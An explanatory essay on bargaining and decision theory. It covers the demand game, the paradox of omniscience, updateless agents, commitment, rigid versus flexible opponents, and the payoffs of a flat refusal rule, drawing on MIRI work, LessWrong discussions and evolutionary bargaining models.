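# Can an agent that refuses to be exploited by rigid opponents still get the best deal from flexible ones?

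## The demand game, and how the better predictor ends up with less

Game theory studies decisions in which the outcome of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. Wolfgang Schwarz defines it this way in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and adds that such decisions need no separate theory of rationality, because an agent in a game should still pick the option with the highest expected payoff. In bargaining, for example, two parties can both gain from a deal, but they have to divide the gain, and what each can get depends on what the other will accept.

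The demand game is one of the simplest models of bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, without seeing the other's. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. If they add up to more, both receive nothing. For example, players who write 4 and 3 receive $4 and $3, and nobody gets the remaining $3. If both write 6, they receive nothing.

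In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a case in which a player who can predict the other's number does badly at this game, though one might expect the ability to help. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as part of an inquiry into how artificial agents should make decisions. They credit the game to a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev on the forum LessWrong.

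In their case, a human plays against an agent that can simulate the human completely. The human has no comparable insight into the agent and remembers only hearing that it predicts very well. So the human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1. That is what happens, and the human gets $9 despite being the worse predictor.

Soares and Fallenstein call this result uncomfortable. They find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent, almost as if the human gained a first-mover advantage by being unable to predict it. Steven Brams had earlier called this phenomenon the paradox of omniscience, the surprising proposition that omniscience puts a player at a disadvantage in certain games. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), an article in a philosophy of religion journal, discusses the paradox.

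### Best responses and equilibria

A player's best response is the act that pays it most, given what the other player does. In the demand game, the best response to a demand of *m*, where *m* is anything from 0 to 9, is 10 − *m*. A lower number leaves money unclaimed and a higher one makes the deal fail. Against a demand of 10, every number pays nothing, so all are equally good. This is why the human stops at 9. A demand of 9 leaves the agent one dollar as a reason to give way, but after a demand of 10 it has no reason to prefer 0 to 5 and might well write 5.

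A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player could gain by changing its own choice alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the idea to a 1951 paper in which John Nash proposed it as a general solution for games. In the demand game, all eleven splits that add up to exactly 10 are equilibria, including 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and 2 and 8. A pair of 10s is also an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing its number alone. The concept rules out a 4 against a 3, because either player could have asked for more, but it does not favour an even split over a lopsided one.

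By this standard, neither the human nor the agent made a mistake, because the demands of 9 and 1 were best responses to each other. From the eleven equilibria, the human picked one that was very good for the human and relied on the agent to demand 1.

The trick also works against an imperfect predictor. In the LessWrong thread *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a user called Gram_Stone reduced the game to numbers from 0 to 3, so that the real choice is between asking for 1 and asking for 2. Let *p* be the chance that the predictor foresees a demand of 2 when the human makes one. Asking for 2 then gets the human 2*p* on average, while asking for 1 gets 1, so asking for 2 is better if *p* exceeds one half. For the full game, suppose that the agent writes 5 whenever it fails to foresee a 9, and that a human who asks for 5 is sure to get it. Writing 9 then gets the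 human 9*p* on average, so it beats the safe 5 if the agent's accuracy is above five ninths, or about 56 per cent, which plenty of ordinary judges of character might manage.

### Chicken and the ultimatum game

Gram_Stone's title compares the game to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other one does. Others in the thread objected to the comparison, because in the demand game a player who is certain that the other will ask for a lot does best by asking for little. The game is closer to Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both lose heavily if neither does. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. With the following payoffs (the row player's first), each driver loses 100 in a crash.

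| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

A driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight, since −1 beats −100, and to go straight if the other swerves, since 5 beats 0. That gives two equilibria, each with one winner and one loser. In a third, both drivers randomise and go straight with a probability of 5/104, a little under 5 per cent.

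In Chicken, a driver who can foresee the other's choice has the same problem as the agent in the demand game. If the other driver resolves to go straight, the predictor predicts this and swerves, getting −1. One participant in the thread offered the folklore version, that if you play Chicken with God, God loses. Another observed that a rock resting on the accelerator can beat any intelligent opponent. A third fairly objected that a rock has no preferences and so cannot win anything, but the example still works with a driver who panics or reacts slowly in place of the rock. Brams discusses the problem at length in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, where Chicken is one of the games.

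Refusing a 9 in the demand game costs the agent $1 and the human $9. In the driving game, an agent that goes straight at a driver who will not swerve loses 99 points more than if it had swerved. A rule of never giving way therefore risks a small loss in the demand game and a very large one in the driving game, even though the best-responding predictor ends up with less in both.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. According to the article *Ultimatum Game*, people in experiments almost always accept an offer of $5 and are more likely to refuse the further the offer falls below that.

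The human who writes 9 is in effect offering the agent $1. Many people in the agent's seat would turn that down.

### Acts, policies and the updateless agent

The human's plan depends on a belief about the agent's policy, namely how it would respond to a 9. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation it might face; Soares and Fallenstein define it as a map from observations to actions. For an agent that foresees the other player's number, a policy in the demand game is a list of eleven replies, one for each number it might foresee. One such list gives a best response to every number: 10 against a 0, 9 against a 1, and so on down to 1 against a 9. Another gives 5 against every number.

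Policies matter because other people can react to them before the agent acts. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmail case in which a researcher has obtained an agent's program and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher also has a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. Being very cautious, the researcher will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. Suppose the agent takes its situation as given and chooses the act with the best effects. Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so the agent pays. The researcher released the virus because they foresaw this, and would not have released it against an agent with a policy of refusing.

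An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning the facts of its situation. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposes such an agent, which never revises its probabilities in light of what it observes. When it receives an input, it uses its original probabilities to work out what would follow from each output its program could give to that input. The consequences include how anyone who runs or predicts the program behaves. The agent refuses to pay the blackmailer even after seeing the virus, because refusing in that situation keeps the situation from arising.

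In the demand game, an updateless agent hands over $9 out of $10 to a person who merely asked for it. The agent's being updateless makes the case more awkward, since decision theorists recommend such agents partly because they resist threats.

The one version of updateless decision theory that Soares and Fallenstein write out as an algorithm shows why. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it looks for a mathematical proof that adopting one of the available policies leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In a variant of the blackmail case, the search starts with the outcome of losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to that outcome, because the researcher will blackmail an agent that pays. It does find a proof for refusing, because the researcher predicts the agent by running the same program and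 gets the same refusal, so the agent refuses.

The same search goes differently in the demand game. The blackmailer examines the agent's program and would have behaved differently had the program been different, but the human reasoned from hearsay about powerful predictors to the number 9 without ever consulting the program. The agent can simulate that reasoning in full, so it can prove that the human writes 9 whatever the agent itself does. The search starts at $10 and works down, but no policy yields more than $1, so it continues to $1, where it finds a proof for writing 1 and stops.

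### The argument that prediction harms the predictor

Laid out in steps, the argument is short.

1. The agent foresees that the human will write 9.
2. Nothing the agent writes can change the 9.
3. Against a 9, writing 1 pays $1 and every other number pays nothing.
4. The agent writes whatever pays it most given what it foresees, so it writes 1.
5. The human expects all this, and so writes 9.

Removing step 1 shows how prediction hurts the agent. If the agent could not foresee the 9 and wrote 5 as a reasonable guess, a demand of 9 would make the deal fail. A human who expected that 5 would therefore ask for 5 as well, and the agent would collect $5 instead of the $1 it gets by predicting.

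One participant in the thread questioned step 3, remarking that God is usually supposed to be willing to punish defectors and would presumably accept a small loss to do so. The reply was that if God cares enough about punishment, the payoffs are no longer those in the table and the players are in a different game. That seems right, and it limits what one can infer from people who reject $1 in experiments, since they may want something besides money. The argument is about an agent that wants only money, and that agent still has the problem.

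Steps 2 and 4 are where the better replies apply, though the people who made them did not always say so.

Some readers denied that the better predictor had lost to a worse one. They said the human predicted the agent perfectly well, since the human correctly expected it to write 1. On this view both players predict successfully, but one acts while the other only reacts, so the one who only reacts naturally does worse. The participant who made this point suggested adding some randomness to the agent's replies to test whether 9 was still the best number to write. Gram_Stone answered that the two players predict in different ways. The agent can work out anything the human will do, while the human drew one inference from one known fact about the agent and could not have got the same result against an agent that predicts poorly.

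Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is more useful. The human knows the one part of the agent's policy they need, which is how it replies to a demand of 9. The agent knows everything about the human but can only use that knowledge to lower its own demand. So the agent's skill at prediction hurts it only when the human is also right about how the agent uses its predictions.

A similar point came up in 2009, in the comments under Dai's post. They discussed his older essay *Smart Losers*, about players whom others expect to defect whenever those players know that nobody is watching. A commenter observed that being smart hurts such players only when others know about it, so it is best to be secretly smart. Someone also replied that concealment would have been too hard for our ancestors, who lived in gossiping tribes and would have had to play dumb nearly all the time. The observation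 applies fully to the demand game. If nobody had heard of the agent's abilities, a human facing it would have no reason to write 9. If that human wrote 5, the agent would foresee this and also write 5. But hiding one's abilities only avoids the problem, and an agent with a reputation cannot do it.

Another reply is that the human in effect moved first. This goes back to Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on bargaining made commitment a central idea in game theory. An agent makes a commitment when it removes some of its own later options, or binds itself to a policy, in a way that others can learn about. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school, and quotes how he put it: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so it does not have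 to convince anyone that it will stay. Schelling says that burning one's bridges may be enough to undo an opponent, and that weakness in bargaining is often strength.

One participant in the thread disputed that the human had committed to anything, saying that writing a number is making a move and that calling a move a commitment is playing with terminology. The defender of the comparison conceded the difference but replied that the effect on the game is the same, because in both cases the other player has fewer options left to consider. Another participant said that the outcome does not change if one player shows the number and leaves the room before the other has written anything.

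In the example of leaving the room, the second player doesn't need to predict anything, because the 9 is already on the table, and the best response is still 1. In the original game, the agent's prediction saves the human the trouble of committing. Commitment in Schelling's sense usually requires making the choice hard to reverse and making the other side aware of it, and both can be difficult. Against a perfect predictor the human needs to do neither, no matter who writes first. The agent sees the number without being told, and because it foresees what the human will finally write, second thoughts included, it has no reason to expect the human to back down.

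The reply correctly explains the human's advantage, which is the ordinary one of moving first in view of the other player. It is a weaker defence of the agent, because the agent still ends up with only $1. One participant defended that result on the ground that the agent is better off than before the game began. That is true compared with not playing, but a less obliging agent might have had $5, which is $4 more.

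The remaining reply is that an agent of this kind should never have had such a policy. One participant asked whether an updateless agent couldn't turn itself into a player that always writes 9, if it would gain by doing so. Always writing 9 isn't a good policy, because the agent gets $9 from anyone who yields and nothing from anyone else, and two such agents get nothing from each other. But an agent can refuse to yield without being greedy. It could write 5 on every line of its list. A human who knew this would write 5, the best response, and each would get $5.

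This reply is an objection to step 2. Nothing the agent writes can change the 9, but the agent's policy may have affected which number the human wrote. The human wrote 9 because they expected the agent to give in. If that expectation came from good information about the agent, a different policy would have led the human to expect something else and write a smaller number. In that case the blackmail example is the right model, and the agent should refuse for the same reason.

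Whether this is the right model depends on where the human's expectation came from. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the human remembers hearing that agents of this type are powerful predictors and infers the rest. If this agent had been one that always writes 5, the human would have heard the same thing and still written 9, and both would have got nothing. One person who argued in the 2009 comments that smart agents win made an exception for this situation, where others hold mistaken beliefs about an agent that do not depend on what it really does.

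Decision theory also has no general rule yet for which of the two descriptions applies. If the human's picture of the agent is partly hearsay and partly sound reasoning about how agents of that type work, it is unclear whether a change in the agent's policy would count as changing the human's number. Soares and Fallenstein raise this as an open difficulty for updateless decision theory. They say a full account would have to cover other agents who base their decisions on an imperfect model of how the agent will behave, and nobody has a satisfactory account. The proof-searching version gives a definite answer only because it credits a policy with whatever effects it can prove, and in this case it can prove none.

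So the agent faces players who write 9 for different reasons. Some would write it against any agent, while others write it because they expect it to work and would ask for less if they expected it to fail. Telling them apart is a separate problem. The agent's policy should give nobody a reason to write 9, and it should still collect $5 or more from players who would have adjusted. Always giving the best response achieves neither, because a player who would have settled for 5 soon learns that they don't have to.

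## What makes an opponent rigid

A rigid opponent is a player who would make the same demand whatever the agent's policy was. This definition is counterfactual, so the player's actual demand isn't enough to show whether it is rigid. Let *d*(π) be the opponent's demand when the agent's policy is π. The opponent is rigid if *d*(π) is the same for every policy the agent could have had, and flexible if *d*(π) differs for at least two of those policies.

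Flexible players can be unpleasant to deal with. Someone who writes 9 against agents with a reputation for yielding, and 5 against the rest, is flexible and will take $9 whenever the agent lets them. A long record of never backing down doesn't prove that a player is rigid if all their earlier opponents gave way.

In each of the following cases the agent foresees a 9, and nothing it writes now can alter that.

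| Opponent | Where the 9 came from | If the agent had a reputation for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A jammed machine, like the rock on the accelerator in Chicken | A fault | Still 9 |
| A person who never considered the agent | A lucky number | Still 9 |
| An agent that rewrote itself to demand 9 | It expected others to yield to a player that could not back down | No reason to rewrite itself |
| A device that such an agent built and sent | Its maker expected others to yield to it | No reason to send it |

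The rewritten agent and the device are examples of self-made rigidity, which a player or its maker chose because it expected others to yield. Whether they count as rigid opponents depends on how far back we imagine changing the policy of the agent facing them. Suppose the rewriting happened on Monday and the game is on Tuesday. Changing the policy on Tuesday does not change the 9, but a policy of refusing would have prevented it if the other player had known about it on Sunday. An updateless agent chooses its policy from the Sunday standpoint, when the other player could still respond to it, so for its purposes the rewritten player was flexible.

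Companies do something similar when they put customers through to a clerk who has no authority to change the terms. Arguing with the clerk is pointless, but the managers who wrote the instructions had some idea how customers would react.

### Judging a demand by its origin

One proposal is that the agent should refuse the demand for 9 if somebody arranged it because they expected the agent to yield, and otherwise write 1 and take its dollar. Refusing works by changing the choices of people who foresee it. A driver who refuses to swerve may meet fewer cars with a wedged accelerator, because people who foresee the refusal may decide not to wedge theirs, but the driver will not meet fewer boulders.

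*Ultimatum Game* argues that a farmer should accept a poor harvest, because the yield is a natural feature of the world. The same reasoning does not apply to a robot that someone programmed to reject every offer below $9. If agents gave in to such simple programs, any agent able to modify itself could become one, so giving in would not last as a practice.

People seem to draw a similar distinction. According to the article, 27 per cent of people accept an offer of $2 out of $10 in the ordinary game. It also cites an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which the rules prevented the proposer from offering more than $2, and people were far more likely to accept the same offer. A dislike of unequal outcomes would not explain the difference. The proposer profited from the cap but did not choose it, so the responders were apparently reacting to the choice and not to the profit. They also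 knew about the cap, which made it unusually easy to tell why the offer was low.

Oddly, the proposal lets a rock do better than the agent it replaces, as *ldt and everything else can be irrational* shows in a game almost identical to the demand game. LDT stands for logical decision theory, a family of theories, some of them updateless, in which an agent takes into account that others may reason about its decisions. Two copies of such an agent can get at most $10 between them, so on average each gets $5 or less. If a natural rock with a 9 on it replaces one copy, the other sees that the rock is just a rock and writes 1, so the rock "gets" $9. The displaced agent cannot get the $9 by turning itself into a rock or building a robot that writes 9, because its opponent will look at where the 9 came from and refuse.

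This conflicts with the natural idea that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of logical decision theory, arguing for this because behaving like a rock is simple and takes little effort. He makes an exception for games against opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular decision algorithms. An agent that judges demands by their origin comes close to being such an opponent, because it gives $9 to one player and nothing to another who wrote the same number.

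A commenter on the logical decision theory post therefore placed the game outside the fair problem class, the set of problems in which payoffs depend on an agent's choices and policies but not on the algorithm behind them. The reply was that a theory hardly deserves praise as the best one for fair problems if playing against its own followers counts as unfair. That is a reasonable objection to the praise. It is a weaker objection to the proposal itself, because a rock that someone picked for its winning record is no longer natural, so no designer can field a natural rock.

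### What an agent owes a rock marked "cooperate"

An opponent's rigidity can also work in the agent's favour. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects. Updateless agents cooperate with players whose cooperation depends on their own, but the rock would cooperate regardless, so the agent has no reason to reciprocate. The same reasoning leads the agent to write 1 against a natural 9.

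The answer can change if other players' choices depend on how the agent treats rocks. Suppose that 10 per cent of its possible opponents are cooperate-rocks, and the other 90 per cent cooperate only with a player who both cooperates with them and would cooperate with a rock. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets 2 every time. One that exploits rocks gets 3 from them and 1 from the other opponents, for an average of 1.2, so the agent should cooperate with rocks. With these payoffs, exploiting rocks gives a higher average only if they make up more than half of the opponents.

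That calculation treats every encounter as equally valuable. If the rocks control most of what there is to win, a few disapproving neighbours will not protect them. The theory also doesn't imply that many players would sacrifice a good deal to defend rocks, and whether they would is an open question.

In the demand game, the agent therefore needs to know both where a demand came from and whether onlookers can tell. Writing 1 against a natural 9 is harmless if everyone can see that the 9 is natural, but if onlookers see only that the agent gave way, some may try demanding 9 themselves.

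### Whether the agent can know the origin

An obvious objection is that the proposal rewards players for appearing rigid. If the agent yields to naturally rigid opponents, a greedy player has good reason to imitate one, or to send a representative that does.

The usual reply is that the agent should still reason about whoever gains from the rock. A commenter on a 2025 post about commitment argued more carefully that when an agent refuses a rock's unfair offer, its real opponent is the earlier decision to become a rock or to put one there. The refusal was never meant to persuade the rock, so it doesn't matter that the rock can't decide anything. The capped experiment also suggests that the focus on who gains is wrong, because the proposer there gained from a restriction that somebody else had imposed. The agent should instead consider who chose the restriction and what they expected from it.

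From this, the agent knows whom to think about if there is a maker, but not whether there is one. The same commenter argued that even a perfect disguise will stop working if most of the rocks at the bargaining table are the disguised remains of unfair players, because agents will learn this, suspect every rock and refuse accordingly. This seems to explain why the trick cannot become common. But a few early imitators can still profit, and the agent ends up refusing real rocks too.

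Still, the agent does not have to identify every disguise. Suppose it detects a disguise with probability *e* and refuses whenever it does. A player who sends a disguised demand for 9 then gets 9(1 − *e*) on average, compared with 5 for an open, even demand. The disguise is better for the player only if *e* is below four ninths, or about 44 per cent. If the agent catches half of all disguises, players who know its record therefore have reason not to try one, even if it takes no effort or resources to create. However, *e* also depends on the players, who can study the agent's methods and use a disguise only when they expect it to work.

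### Rigidity that nobody chose

The distinction between natural and self-made rigidity leaves out a case that may be common. For example, a trading firm's founder might be incapable of compromise, and the employees might copy the founder and always demand 9. If many partners yield, the firm prospers and opens branches, while more accommodating firms close. Nobody at the firm adopted the habit because they expected partners to yield, but the agent meets so many demands for 9 only because other partners yielded.

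Suppose a share *y* of partners yield to a 9 and the rest write 5. The rigid firm then does better than one that always demands 5, and so tends to spread, if *y* is above five ninths. If *y* is lower, it does worse and tends to disappear. The threshold is the same for a human who writes 9 against an imperfect predictor.

Refusing this firm will not change its current demand. It may reduce the number of such firms in the future, but one agent in a large population barely affects *y*. The case for refusing is much stronger if many agents reason the same way and so adopt the same policy, because that policy largely determines *y*. An updateless agent that sees itself as deciding for all of them would take this effect into account.

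The agent should ask whether the demand would exist if agents like it refused such demands, not just whether someone expected it to yield. This question covers both the maker who planned on the agent yielding and the firm that got lucky, but it is harder to answer because the agent has to know how a whole population came about and how closely its own policy resembles other people's.

*Ultimatum Game* raises the possibility that selection also shaped the human habit of rejecting low offers, making it an instinct suited to the mix of people our ancestors dealt with.

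### Committing without a model of the agent

A player may also fix its demand without having modelled the agent. The person with the lucky number had no strategy in mind, but a shrewd bargainer might do the same thing on purpose. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that a player who waits to find out what the other side will demand gives up the chance to influence that demand. Each side therefore has a reason to fix its demand independently of the other's decision.

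Such a bargainer makes itself rigid because it counts on others to yield. But it bases this on a guess about agents in general, without looking at the opponent it actually faces. This is the same hearsay problem as in the original demand game, except that here the player has kept itself uninformed.

To an opponent, the agent's policy of refusing can also look like rigidity it chose for itself. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has a third option, "nuke", which gives both players −100. One player can threaten to nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect. Yudkowsky argues that nobody would have a reason to make this threat against a rock that always defects. An agent should therefore be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but it does better to ignore threats, as the rock does.

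*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* responds with the example of a threatener that nukes even rocks. The threatener accepts the occasional loss of 100 to show that victims gain nothing by becoming rocks, which keeps its other victims obedient. Judged by its origin, this rigidity is self-made, so the agent should refuse to give in. But the threatener can apply the same test to the agent, which made itself like a rock because it expected threateners to leave it alone. The threatener should therefore refuse to give in too, and if both follow the proposal, both get −100.

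One way to break the tie is to ask what each side would do if its tactic never worked. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* distinguishes a fallback that is the opponent's best response when talks fail from one the opponent picked only because the other side hates it and will make a deal to avoid it. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying and lets the flat to someone else has the first kind. If talks sometimes fail, the landlord keeps the same fallback, while a player who chose its fallback only to pressure the other side starts to regret the choice.

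This test favours the agent in the nuclear game. A self-interested player would defect there anyway, whereas the threatener loses 100 by nuking, which makes sense only as pressure. The test doesn't favour the agent in the demand game. An agent that writes 5 against a 9 gives up a dollar, and a player who writes 9 against a 5 gives up five. Neither is making a best response to the other, so both fail the test. A separate argument for the even demand is that two players who both make it get paid.

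### The claim that real rocks have no bargaining power

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argues that the worry about rocks is misplaced, at least for very capable agents. It discusses artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that bargain by simulating one another, and the fear that each will rush to bind itself before the other does. According to the post, the thought experiments behind this fear rely on agents so simple that merely thinking about them reveals that they will never budge. Real agents like that would either be stupid, like actual rocks, and have no power, or be made by more intelligent beings, who would then be the true bargaining partners.

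Turning oneself into a rock also works only if others learn of it before they settle their own demands, and the post points out that they can decline to look. Each side would then choose without knowing the other's demand, and would have good reason to pick one that is probably compatible with it, such as half.

The post adds a rule for near misses. Suppose two players divide a pie, and each blindly claims 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end with 47 per cent, a modest loss. The extra punishment is meant to deter big claims. Without it, a player who claimed 70 per cent against an opponent claiming 51 would still end with 49, as much as any smaller claim could have secured, and would have had a chance at 70 if the opponent had turned out to be timid. With it, the player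 who claims 70 ends with 28 per cent and the opponent with 9.

In a note of 13 April, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because each side has to choose its commitment without accidentally imagining the other so accurately that the other gains influence over it. In a note of 16 April, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns an exception that an agent might add to its policy of refusing, under which it yields to any player that became a rock before realising that the agent would make such an exception. If sensible agents all add it, anyone who becomes a rock without knowing that this wins will win, and the race to commit may start again. Yet each agent seems only to gain by adding it, because it gets something from those rocks and does not attract more of them, since by definition they were not responding to the exception. The author withdrew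 to the weaker claim that the pie rule keeps a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster.

The commenter who had argued that refusal punishes the earlier decision did not rely on blind commitment, and the author came to think that the commenter's account might be better. That account requires that an agent's refusal can influence much simpler minds, which cannot simulate the agent. The author at first thought this impossible, then suggested that a complex mind's decisions may be built from simpler procedures, some of which a simple mind can imagine. That is plausible for a rule as plain as "don't reward people for being immovable", which anyone can guess at without simulating anybody, but it doesn't help with a player who never tried to guess.

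The firm with the uncompromising founder also falls outside the post's two categories of rock, the powerless and the manufactured. It isn't manufactured, because nobody designed it to exploit anyone, so there is no cleverer party behind it to bargain with. It may not be powerless either, since years of dealing with partners who yield may have made it very rich.

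## What a flat refusal rule gains and what it loses

An agent that cannot tell where a demand came from can still decide in advance the largest demand it will accept. The simplest such policy, a flat refusal rule, is never to accept a demand above 5. Suppose the agent sees the other player's number, *m*, before writing its own. If *m* is 5 or less, the agent writes 10 − *m*. If *m* is higher, the agent writes 5, so the total exceeds 10 and both players get nothing.

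How much this rule earns depends on the agent's opponents. Suppose a share *q* of them are fixed players, who write 9 against everyone. The rest are informed players, who know the agent's policy and write the highest number it will accept, up to 9, so the agent always gains at least $1 by agreeing.

An agent that always yields gets $1 from a fixed player and $1 from an informed player, who knows that the agent will accept a 9. An agent that follows the flat refusal rule gets nothing from fixed players and $5 from informed ones, so refusing costs it $1 against each fixed player and gains it $4 against each informed one. If *q* is the share of fixed players, the refusing agent gets $5(1 − *q*) on average. That is more than $1 if *q* is below 0.8, meaning there are fewer than four fixed players for every informed one.

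The break-even share is much lower when a failed deal does more damage. In the version of Chicken described earlier, an agent that always swerves gets −1 from everybody, because informed drivers go straight at it. An agent that never swerves gets −100 from fixed drivers and 5 from informed ones, who swerve. If a share *q* of drivers are fixed, its average is 5 − 105*q*, which is better than −1 only if *q* is below 6/105, or about 5.7 per cent. Refusing to swerve is therefore the worse policy when one driver in ten is fixed, whereas in the demand game an agent can refuse without losing out even when three quarters of its opponents are fixed.

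### Players who misjudge the limit

The calculation so far makes the rule look better than it is, because the only deals the rule destroys in it are bad ones. The rule can also destroy deals with players who would gladly adjust to the agent's policy but are mistaken about it. Suppose these players think the agent will accept 6, so they write 6 whether it yields or refuses. They would write 5 if someone showed them the refusing agent's list of replies. The yielding agent gets $4 from each of them, while the refusing agent gets nothing.

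The table is for a population of 30 per cent fixed, 30 per cent mistaken and 40 per cent informed players. It multiplies each type's share by what the agent gets from that type. The last two columns are for an agent that can identify types. This agent accepts the demands of fixed and mistaken players and holds informed players to 5.

| Type and share | Always yield | Refuse above 5 | Identify each type | Identify, but informed players pass as fixed |
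|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Mistaken, 0.3 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Informed, 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| **Average, in dollars** | **1.9** | **2.0** | **3.5** | **1.9** |

Refusing still earns the agent more than yielding, but only by ten cents, and it is very wasteful. A yielding agent always makes a deal, so the two players together receive $10 every game. The refusing agent makes a deal in four games out of ten, so together they receive $4 on average. Its opponents therefore receive $6.10 less on average than they would from a yielding agent.

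A small change in the mix of players can also reverse the result. If *i* is the share of informed players and *k* the share of mistaken ones, yielding earns 1 + 3*k* and refusing earns 5*i*. If three players in a hundred move from the informed group to the mistaken group, yielding earns more than refusing, 1.99 compared with 1.85.

A refusing agent therefore has good reason to make its limit known. If all the mistaken players learned the limit, they would write 5 and the agent would earn 5 × 0.7, or $3.50. The yielding agent would do worse if the same players understood it better, because they would discover that it accepts a 9, and its average would fall to $1.

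Identifying types also yields $3.50, but only while informed players cannot pass as fixed. An informed player who does so gets $9 instead of $5. If they all do, the agent gets $1.90, slightly less than if it refused everybody. The agent can also do better than the flat rule without recognising anyone on sight. It can wait to see who gives way. It can also accept excessive demands some of the time, which earns close to $3.20 in this population.

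### Where the limit should be

These figures don't show that 5 is the right limit. If the agent accepts anything up to 6, the informed players write 6 and leave it $4, and the mistaken players' deals go through as well. It then earns 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 4, or $2.80, which is well above $2. But this assumes that the mistaken players still write 6. If they always overestimate the limit by one, they will now write 7, and the agent will earn $1.60.

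A lower limit can look even better. An agent that refuses anything above 1 gets $9 from each informed player and nothing from the rest, for an average of $3.60. This is awkward because the agent has become the sort of player that the rule was meant to deal with. The average is high because the informed players in the example have no limit of their own. The agent would get nothing against a copy of itself.

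The case for 5 therefore also has to come from the other players' choices. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a wider range of agents accept fair demands than unfair ones, because fair demands are in some sense symmetric. Economists have found similar results in models where bargaining rules compete. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, modelled a population of obstinate agents, whose demands don't depend on the opponent, and sophisticated agents, who adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. When everyone knows how much there is to divide, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, modelled players who respond to samples of past demands, and also found that only a state where everyone demands half could resist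 newcomers with a different rule.

Ellingsen's result changes when the environment is noisy enough. Sophisticated agents then survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some deals fail. An agent following the flat rule has to know how much half is, so a fixed limit does badly when the sum is uncertain. Suppose the sum is $8 or $12 with equal probability, and a player has decided beforehand to insist on $5. Two such players get nothing when the sum is $8 and $5 each when it is $12, an average of $2.50. Against one of these players, a player who learns the sum and takes what the other leaves gets $3 or $7, an average of $5.

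Even when everyone knows the sum, the habit of insisting on half can break down. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm*, simulated 100 agents who bargained with random partners for 50,000 periods, copied successful players and occasionally switched strategy at random. With only obstinate strategies available, nearly everyone soon demanded half. Dawid and Dermietzel then added a responsive strategy, which recognises the opponent's strategy and takes whatever an obstinate opponent leaves. In one run, the even split lasted until about period 23,000. By then many agents had become responsive, and a few agents who started demanding everything did so well that others copied them. The responsive agents disappeared, which left the greedy ones with nobody to exploit. Demands stayed high for almost 10,000 periods, and many deals failed.

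This happens because agents who insist on half and agents who yield all get half when they meet only each other. Refusing then has no advantage, so the number of refusers can drift down. Once more than half the population yields, a player who demands nearly everything does better than one who demands half. In the demand game, where the greediest useful demand is 9, the threshold is five ninths.

The table leaves out this point in favour of refusing. An agent that turns down a 9 also protects people who would have accepted it, though it bears the whole loss itself. The simulations may be weak evidence, however, because their agents imitate and do not reason, and the frequency and length of the breakdowns depended heavily on how the agents imitated. In one set-up, scaled to a sum of $10, the best possible average payoff was $5. The actual average was $2.97 when each agent compared five others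 before copying one, and $4.60 when it compared all hundred.

### Refusing when it loses money

An agent loses money at the moment it refuses, whether the other player is informed or fixed. If it made an exception for cases in which refusing loses money, it would therefore always yield. Informed players would know this and write 9, so the agent would lose the benefits of the rule.

The agent has reason to follow the rule even in an encounter where it plainly loses, because the $5 it gets from an informed player depends on what it would do if that player wrote 9. The agent rarely has to refuse a 9 from an informed player, but it does lose a dollar with each fixed player it meets. An updateless agent accepts that loss because the refusing policy does better overall in the table above.

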